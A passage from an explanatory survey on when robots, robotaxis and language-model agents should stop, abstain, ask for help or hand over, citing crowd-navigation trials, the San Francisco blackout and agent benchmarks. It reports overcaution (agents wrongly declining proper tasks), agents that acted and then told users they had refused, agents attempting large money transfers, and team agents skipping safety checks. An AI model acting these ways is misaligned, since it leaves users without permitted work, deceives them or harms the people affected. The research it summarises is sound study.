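| The robot takes a long detour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The robot goes through and both people step aside | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

The third combination is the most probable, so the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination. It then observes the people again and repeats the calculation. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the new observations outweigh the assumption that this person will make room, and the robot goes around.

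### 488 runs through a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these ideas in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot about as big as a human torso had to travel six metres through the crowd. The researchers completed 488 runs with several planners and with human operators. They counted a run as unsafe if they had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was giving way.

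| Planner | Considers several destinations for each person | Expects people to make room | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | yes | no | 63% of 126 |
| Simple cooperative | no | yes | 28% of 89 |
| Full cooperative | yes | yes | 19% of 108 |

The simple cooperative planner modeled each person more crudely than the non-cooperative planner did, yet it was more than twice as safe. This is good evidence that the non-cooperative planner was less safe because it didn't account for people's reactions to the robot. It often made the robot creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

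The cooperative planners also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in every run, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed down or stopped whenever a collision seemed possible. It was never unsafe, but it made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre and had to wait for the cafeteria to empty.

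### Where the problem stands in 2026

Researchers are still working to prevent freezing. *TASC* (November 2026) describes planners that freeze in dense crowds because they do not model how people make room.

Many newer planners learn from simulated crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained one with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a three-metre square, then tested it with up to 21. In the densest crowd, it reached its goal without a collision 86 percent of the time and was stationary less than 1 percent of the time. ORCA, an older method in which each agent makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision, succeeded 75 percent of the time and froze more often, although it was given everyone's exact position and speed.

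Results like these depend on how the simulated people behave. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested planners on scenes from recordings of real pedestrians. In one version the simulated people moved out of the robot's way, and in the other they followed their recorded paths and ignored the robot. Their own planner, HiCrowd, steers the robot to join groups that are walking in a suitable direction.

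| Planner | Reached goal, people react | Reached goal, people don't react | Time stationary, people react | Time stationary, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Direct planner without group-following | 98% | 76% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| ORCA | 77% | 61% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| SARL, an earlier learned planner | 78% | 24% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

SARL froze less when people didn't react to it, but only because it collided with them in 71 percent of those tests. A low freezing rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a planner copes with crowds. HiCrowd did well on both freezing and collisions, but it still collided in 12 percent of the tests in which people didn't react.

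Zhu and colleagues also sent their robot across a busy museum 20 times and saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, it moved only while a person held its handle. Visitors may have been making room for that person.

Some benchmarks leave out people's reactions to the robot on purpose. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulator in which 20 simulated people avoid each other but not the robot, so a planner can't succeed by forcing them aside. This also removes the cooperation that gets people through real crowds. It makes sense to test with both kinds of crowd, since a real one is likely to include some people who make room for the robot and some who haven't noticed it.

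### Two cars at a crossing

Two driverless cars can freeze each other. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, describes two vehicles that meet at a crossroads, where each can stop or continue. A car loses time if it stops, and both lose time if they collide. To put numbers on this, suppose that waiting while the other car crosses costs 1, waiting while the other also waits costs 2, and a collision costs each car 100:

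| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **Car 1 waits** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

If car 1 thinks car 2 will go with probability p, its expected payoff is −100p if it goes and −p − 2(1 − p), or p − 2, if it waits. Going is better only if p is below 2/101, so car 1 should wait unless it is more than about 98 percent sure that car 2 will wait.

Now suppose each car predicts that the other will go. Waiting is then the best response, so both wait, and both predictions are wrong. Two cars that assume the worst also wait, since the worst result of waiting is −2 and the worst result of going is −100. Unless something changes, the cars will wait indefinitely. This outcome is worse than the one on the three-lane road, where two cautious drivers who stay in lane lose nothing.

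Common knowledge of rationality can't get two stopped cars moving, because waiting and going are each the best response to some belief about what the other car will do. Learning may not help either. If both cars run the same software and grow more confident each second that the other will stay put, they will both reach 98 percent confidence at the same moment and both go.

The cars need something that makes them act differently from one another, such as a convention that the first to arrive goes first, or that the car on the right does. *Decentralized Collision Avoidance* mentions an earlier system of traffic rules that prevents collisions and deadlocks among robots, provided that all the robots obey and the environment meets special conditions. It also mentions robots that each plan their own way around others they detect, but these robots can get stuck and have no way to detect that they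 are.

The cars can also break the tie at random, but the result depends on the method. The game has an equilibrium in which each car goes with probability 2/101. If the cars made this choice repeatedly without seeing each other, at least one would move in about one round in 25, and one in a hundred of those rounds would end in a collision.

A random delay works much better, because the cars can watch each other. Suppose each car picks a delay between 0 and 5 seconds, then sets off unless the other has already started. If a car needs a quarter of a second to notice that the other is moving, both will start about 10 percent of the time. They can then brake and pick new delays. Both will start twice in a row only about 1 percent of the time.

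### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars already had a convention for dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

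In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that a car waits until a remote worker has answered. Workers normally answer quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, or return to their depots.

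These cars froze somewhat differently from the way Trautman described. Waymo says they were waiting for a person to answer, and does not mention a failure to find a path through traffic. But the cars were also following a policy that made sense for a single car and worked badly when many followed it at once.

Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If ten cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits one minute, and their waits total 5.5 minutes. If a hundred do, the last one waits ten minutes, and the total is 505 minutes. Ten times as many requests cause about 92 times as much waiting. A check that causes little delay when cars need it at different times can cause very long delays when one event makes all their predictions uncertain at once.

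Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

### How much harm the stops caused

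Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also recorded 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, in which a car is stopped for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars.

These figures don't give a failure rate for dark junctions, because some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. They also count stops rather than cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, referred to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 in the area.

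The city's records show what some of the stops did to other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed together with its emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. There had been six on the previous Saturday. Among the effects it describes:

- A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
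- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire.
- Seven of the incidents involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported. The backlog of requests also doesn't explain every incident, because firefighters had to move a Waymo out of the way at the burning substation at around 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the requests piled up.

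### What Waymo changed

Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can react sooner. It can also mark a whole region as without power, which gives cars there more reason to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they ask for confirmation less often. The marker works a little like the uphill rule on the three-lane road, since it gives every Waymo the same information from outside the situation, but other drivers cannot learn from it what the Waymos will do.

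Fewer checks mean fewer blocked junctions, but possibly more cars that cross when they shouldn't. To judge whether the checks were worth the blockages, we would need to know how often a remote worker told a car not to go. Waymo didn't include this figure in its answers to the regulator about the blackout.

### Stopping is an action too

In the joining example, an agent that abstained got 0 whatever its co-player did. When a car stops in the road, however, the harm depends on where it stops, who is behind it and how many other cars have also stopped.

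In the crossing game, let c be the loss to each car when both wait. Going is then better than waiting if p is below c/(99 + c), which is about 2 percent when c is 2 and 9 percent when c is 10. A designer who underestimates c will therefore build a car that waits too often. But raising c also makes the car accept a greater risk of collision, so it is usually better to find a less harmful way of stopping. For example, a car that pulls over and parks is still abstaining, but it leaves room for an ambulance to pass, which a car waiting in the middle of a junction may not.

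People also have to predict what a stopped machine will do next. Trautman and colleagues note that when the planner in the cafeteria stopped the robot completely, people couldn't tell whether it was switched off or waiting for them. The full cooperative planner instead turned the robot on the spot while searching for a way through, which made its intention easier to see. The experiment's definition of safety did not account for this difference, and it counted the planner that stopped as perfectly safe however long the robot blocked people's way.

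A test with a single car would miss most of what went wrong in San Francisco, because the delays grew with the number of cars that requested help. SFMTA has asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and to rehearse those plans with the city on request. Waymo presented its own changes at a city hearing in March 2026, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the city's supervisors were not convinced the changes would be enough.

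## Language-model agents that may refuse, ask or hand over

A language-model agent that is unsure what to do can refuse, ask a question or pass the task to someone else. These options usually do less harm than stopping a car at a junction, provided the agent uses them before doing something it can't undo.

### From unanswerable questions to unwise actions

Researchers first studied abstention in question answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science.

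*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers fail to reflect this. Similarly, Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's internal estimates about an opponent are often better than its stated ones.

An agent with tools can cause harm directly, for example by cancelling a flight, while a wrong answer causes harm only if someone relies on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, therefore tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and the other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong.

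The researchers use eight kinds of detail. Five are present from the start: the request leaves out something essential, has several meanings, contradicts itself, would have serious consequences that the user may not have considered, or needs a tool the agent lacks. The other three arise during the task: an essential tool fails, two sources disagree (for example, the user mentions a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm), or a new risk appears.

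They count an agent as abstaining if the episode ends in a refusal or a question and the agent has used no critical tool, meaning one that makes the change the user asked for. This is abstaining in the sense of declining to act, but the agent must also say so. An agent that silently stops halfway does not count, and neither does one that makes the change while expressing doubts. About half the tasks ask only for information and have no critical tools, so in those tasks only the agent's reply determines whether it abstained.

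The main score is the share of pairs in which an agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that refuses at random with probability r scores r(1 − r), which is at most 25 percent.

### What the agents got right, and what they wrongly declined

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done and 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. These are six of the models, with all figures in percent:

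| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both versions right | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | about 19 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 49.6 | about 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | about 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 52.0 | 33.4 | about 12 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | about 15 |

The last column gives the share of proper tasks that each model declined. It follows from two statistics that Liu and colleagues report: d′, which measures how well a model tells the two versions apart, and c, which measures how strongly it leans towards acting. If F is the share it wrongly declined, then

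z(F) = −c − d′/2,

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For Opus 4.7, d′ is 1.73 and c is 0.01, so z(F) is −0.875 and F is about 19 percent. The remaining failures on proper tasks are mostly unfinished work. Kimi K2.5, for example, failed 36 percent of these tasks but declined only about 12 percent.

The top two models have almost the same score, but Opus 4.7 declined more often. Its refusal rate was about 13 or 14 points higher both on tasks it should have declined and on tasks it should have done. If half of all tasks called for abstaining, as in the benchmark, the two models would be about equally good for a user who minds both mistakes equally. In practice, most requests are probably fine to carry out. If only one in 20 called for abstaining, Opus 4.7 would be the better choice only if a wrong action were at least 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

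Models correctly abstained in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved making a change and 61.8 percent of those that involved only getting information, so they were no more careful when an action would change something.

When agents should have abstained, they fell into four groups:

- In 59.9 percent of runs, they abstained properly.
- In 19.7 percent, they neither held back nor objected.
- In 17.8 percent, they did no harm but never told the user that anything was wrong.
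- In 2.6 percent, they did what they shouldn't have and then told the user that they had refused.

The last group is small but probably the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to check. Where the problem came up during the task, 74 percent of the failures happened after a tool had already shown the agent the evidence, so lack of information was often not the cause. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars, which failed only because the simulated bank account didn't hold enough money.

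It is hard to say how much models have improved since AbstentionBench, because Liu and colleagues' tasks are so different from its questions. In Liu and colleagues' results, the newer GPT-5.5 acted correctly more often than GPT-5 but abstained correctly less often, and DeepSeek's models changed in the same way. Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points respectively. But those comparisons go from a small model (Haiku or Flash) to a large one (Opus or Pro), so size may explain some of the improvement, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made little difference to abstaining on questions.

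The software around a model also affects its results. When Liu and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in a different agent framework and through a different provider, it abstained correctly in 92.2 percent of cases. It got both versions right in 64.1 percent of pairs, higher than any score in the main comparison. Each model ran each task only once in that comparison, so gaps of a few points mean little. Models released since May 2026 may do better.

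### Telling another agent why

A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason, especially when another agent has to decide what happens next. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Shopify, for agents to give such reasons. Shopify's assistant for merchants has a coordinator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that passes requests to smaller specialised agents. One selects groups of customers, and another answers questions about sales.

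The specialised agents used to answer regardless. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the agent had no way to filter by gender or age, so it searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". It found none, and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers. Under EARS, the agent instead returns one of four reasons and a short explanation:

| Reason | Example | What the coordinator can do |
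|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | ask what would indicate such an interest |
| Insufficient input | customers who bought certain brass instruments | ask which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | men aged 30 to 50 | explain the limit and suggest other filters |
| Misrouting | people who visited repeatedly but never bought | send the request to another agent first |

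To train the agents, Xie and colleagues had people label 1,202 requests as answerable or as belonging to one of the four categories. They used these labels to refine the instructions for four language models acting as judges. The judges then sorted real requests, and the researchers accepted an abstention label only if all four agreed. They fine-tuned the specialised agents on 13,853 examples, of which 1,086 called for abstaining.

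In a test with 4,000 requests, agents without abstention training responded correctly 68.5 percent of the time. Describing the four categories in the prompt raised this to 70.5 percent, and EARS raised it to 78.9 percent. Almost all of the gain came from the customer-selection agent, which needed to abstain on 23.8 percent of its requests. The sales agent rarely needed to abstain, and its results barely changed.

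Xie and colleagues also ran EARS on 2,000 real requests without showing merchants the results. Outside experts rated 84 percent of its sessions successful, compared with 71.5 percent for the existing system. The agents caught 70 percent of the requests they should have declined, and 93 percent of their refusals were correct. These figures and the agents' overall accuracy of 93 percent imply that they wrongly declined about 1 percent of the requests they could have answered. That rate is far lower than for the models in AgentAbstain, but the EARS agents were trained on the same kinds of request they later received.

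### Letting a rule decide

Both approaches leave the decision to a language model. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026), the language model can only propose an action. A separate program, the guard, permits the action only if certain conditions hold in an exact record of what each agent knows. If the guard denies the action, it reports which condition failed. The language model can't override a denial, however confident it is.

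Their formal model covers agents that each start with one secret and share everything they know whenever they call each other. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara are such agents, and a rule lets Ann hand Bob a task only if she knows that he has Cara's secret. Ann has called Bob, who was then supposed to call Cara. Ann can't see calls between other agents, so two histories are possible for her:

| Possible history | Ann's probability | Does Bob have Cara's secret? |
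|---|---|---|
| Bob has called Cara | 0.99 | yes |
| Bob has not called Cara | 0.01 | no |

Ann is 99 percent confident that Bob has Cara's secret, but she doesn't know it, because everything she has observed is compatible with Bob not having it. Nasiri and colleagues define knowledge as probability one, so the guard denies the action, and would deny it even if she were 99.9999 percent confident. If Ann calls Bob again and learns Cara's secret from him, her observations rule out every history in which he lacks it, and the guard permits the action.

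Nasiri and colleagues prove that the guard's decisions depend only on which histories are possible, not on how likely each one is, provided each has a probability above zero. So retraining the language model to be more or less confident can't change what the guard permits.

This guard is safe but can forgo a large expected gain. In the joining example, where the payoff is 4 for success and -6 for failure, an agent that is 99 percent confident expects 3.9 from joining, but the guard would stop it and leave it with 0. If the payoff for failure were -1,000 instead, joining would lose about 6 on average, and it would be better to stop the agent. A strict rule therefore makes most sense for actions that could do very large or irreversible harm.

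The guard also depends on its designers to list every possible history. If they forget that a call can drop before the secrets are exchanged, the guard may treat a false belief as knowledge. A Bayesian learner whose prior leaves out its co-player's policy has the same problem.

The design is still theoretical, and its formal part covers only calls, not the messages and tools that real agents use. The proof that a computer can always check the rules covers conditions such as "Ann knows that Bob has the secret", but not "Ann knows that Bob knows that Cara has it". Nasiri and colleagues propose that the system turn to a person for important actions that the rules don't cover.

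### When to ask for help

Asking a person about everything is safe but defeats the purpose of having an agent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can learn to ask less often over time without becoming dangerous.

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action given by the mentor's fixed policy. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

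Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. There are too many separate situations to ask about, and what the agent learns in one may not help it in the next.

Their positive result needs three main assumptions:

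- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** What the mentor would do in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety can be at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.
- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic.
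- **The mentor is available.** It answers every question in time for the agent to act on the answer.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake small.

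Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. If n numbers describe each situation then, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the gap between the two chances shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

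| Numbers describing a situation | Gap in safety, T = 1,000,000 | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These are only the main terms of upper bounds, so the agent may do better. But the bounds guarantee little in complex situations unless the agent has a very long time to learn.

The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, so is the agent. The assumption that the mentor always answers in time failed for Waymo's cars when many asked for help at once.

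Earlier methods for deciding when to ask mostly relied on Bayesian beliefs about the world, so they needed a prior that included the true world or something close to it. Plaut and colleagues avoid needing such a prior by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. That may be a poor assumption around other agents. At a crossing, for example, a small difference in arrival times can reverse which car should go first.

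### Teams in which nobody checks

An agent that would raise a problem when working alone may not raise it in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

In one task, the agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In another task, they built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

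Teams generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 points lower than the single agent's, but the team's recommender was only 3 points worse. Other models showed a different pattern, so a small gap on one task doesn't mean a model is safe in teams.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to have any agent test the finished sepsis software, even though nine agents could have done so. When an agent in a team found a problem, it was also less likely to try to fix it, and some agents wrote that fixing it was someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

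The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Across all five models, these changes raised the safety score by the following number of points compared with an ordinary team:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One programmer leads on safety | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
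| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding problems and trying to fix them account for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. In the recommender task they account for only 16 percent, which is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap well for sepsis but poorly for the recommender. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them at random, so the 84 percent may overstate their effect.

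Predicting teammates could produce this result. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by checking, and everyone loses 4 points if nobody checks. An agent working alone should check. Now suppose it has eight teammates and thinks each will independently check with probability 0.2. The probability that none of them will is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so checking saves the agent about 0.67 points on average, which is less than the 1 point it loses by checking. If all nine agents reason this way, nobody checks, and all of them have predicted the others wrongly.

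Naming a safety lead solves this problem as the uphill rule solves the one on the three-lane road, by giving different roles to agents in identical positions. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure what the agents expected of each other. They suggest a simpler explanation, that models learn in training to stick to the task they are given. A programmer that never looks beyond its own module would leave a problem alone without predicting what its teammates will do.

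### Uncertainty about another agent's policy

Most of these tests concern uncertainty about the task or the world. In AgentAbstain, only the agent's own actions change anything during a task, and Liu and colleagues state that they don't cover when one agent should defer to another. AbstentionBench consists of questions, and Plaut and colleagues' agent is unsure which actions are safe.

The work on several agents comes closer. An EARS agent that reports misrouting has to recognise that another agent is better suited to the request, but it doesn't have to predict what that agent will choose to do. The guard checks what other agents know, but not how they will act. In the team experiment, an agent's best action depended on what its teammates would do, but the researchers tested the effect of team structure, not whether an agent notices that it can't predict a teammate. Language models did have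 to predict a co-player in earlier tests, such as the guessing game and the test of reading programs, but they could not abstain.

Uncertainty about a request and uncertainty about a co-player call for different responses. If a request leaves out which patient's record to send, the agent can ask, and the answer resolves the uncertainty. Asking a co-player what it will do may not resolve it, because the co-player may not do what it says, or may be waiting to see what the agent does before deciding.

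A paired test in the style of AgentAbstain could measure this directly. The agent would decide whether to start the irreversible half of a job that another agent must finish. The two versions of the test would differ only in the other agent's code, with the same instructions and tools in both. In one version the other agent would always finish the job, and in the other its decision to finish would depend on something the first agent can't find out.

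Deciding what counts as the right answer is difficult. In the joining example, with beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8, an agent that assumes the worst abstains and one that uses the midpoint joins, and neither is obviously wrong. A benchmark could avoid this problem by making the loss from failure so large that both agents would abstain. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 6, for example, joining has an expected payoff of about −347 at the midpoint and less in the worst case.
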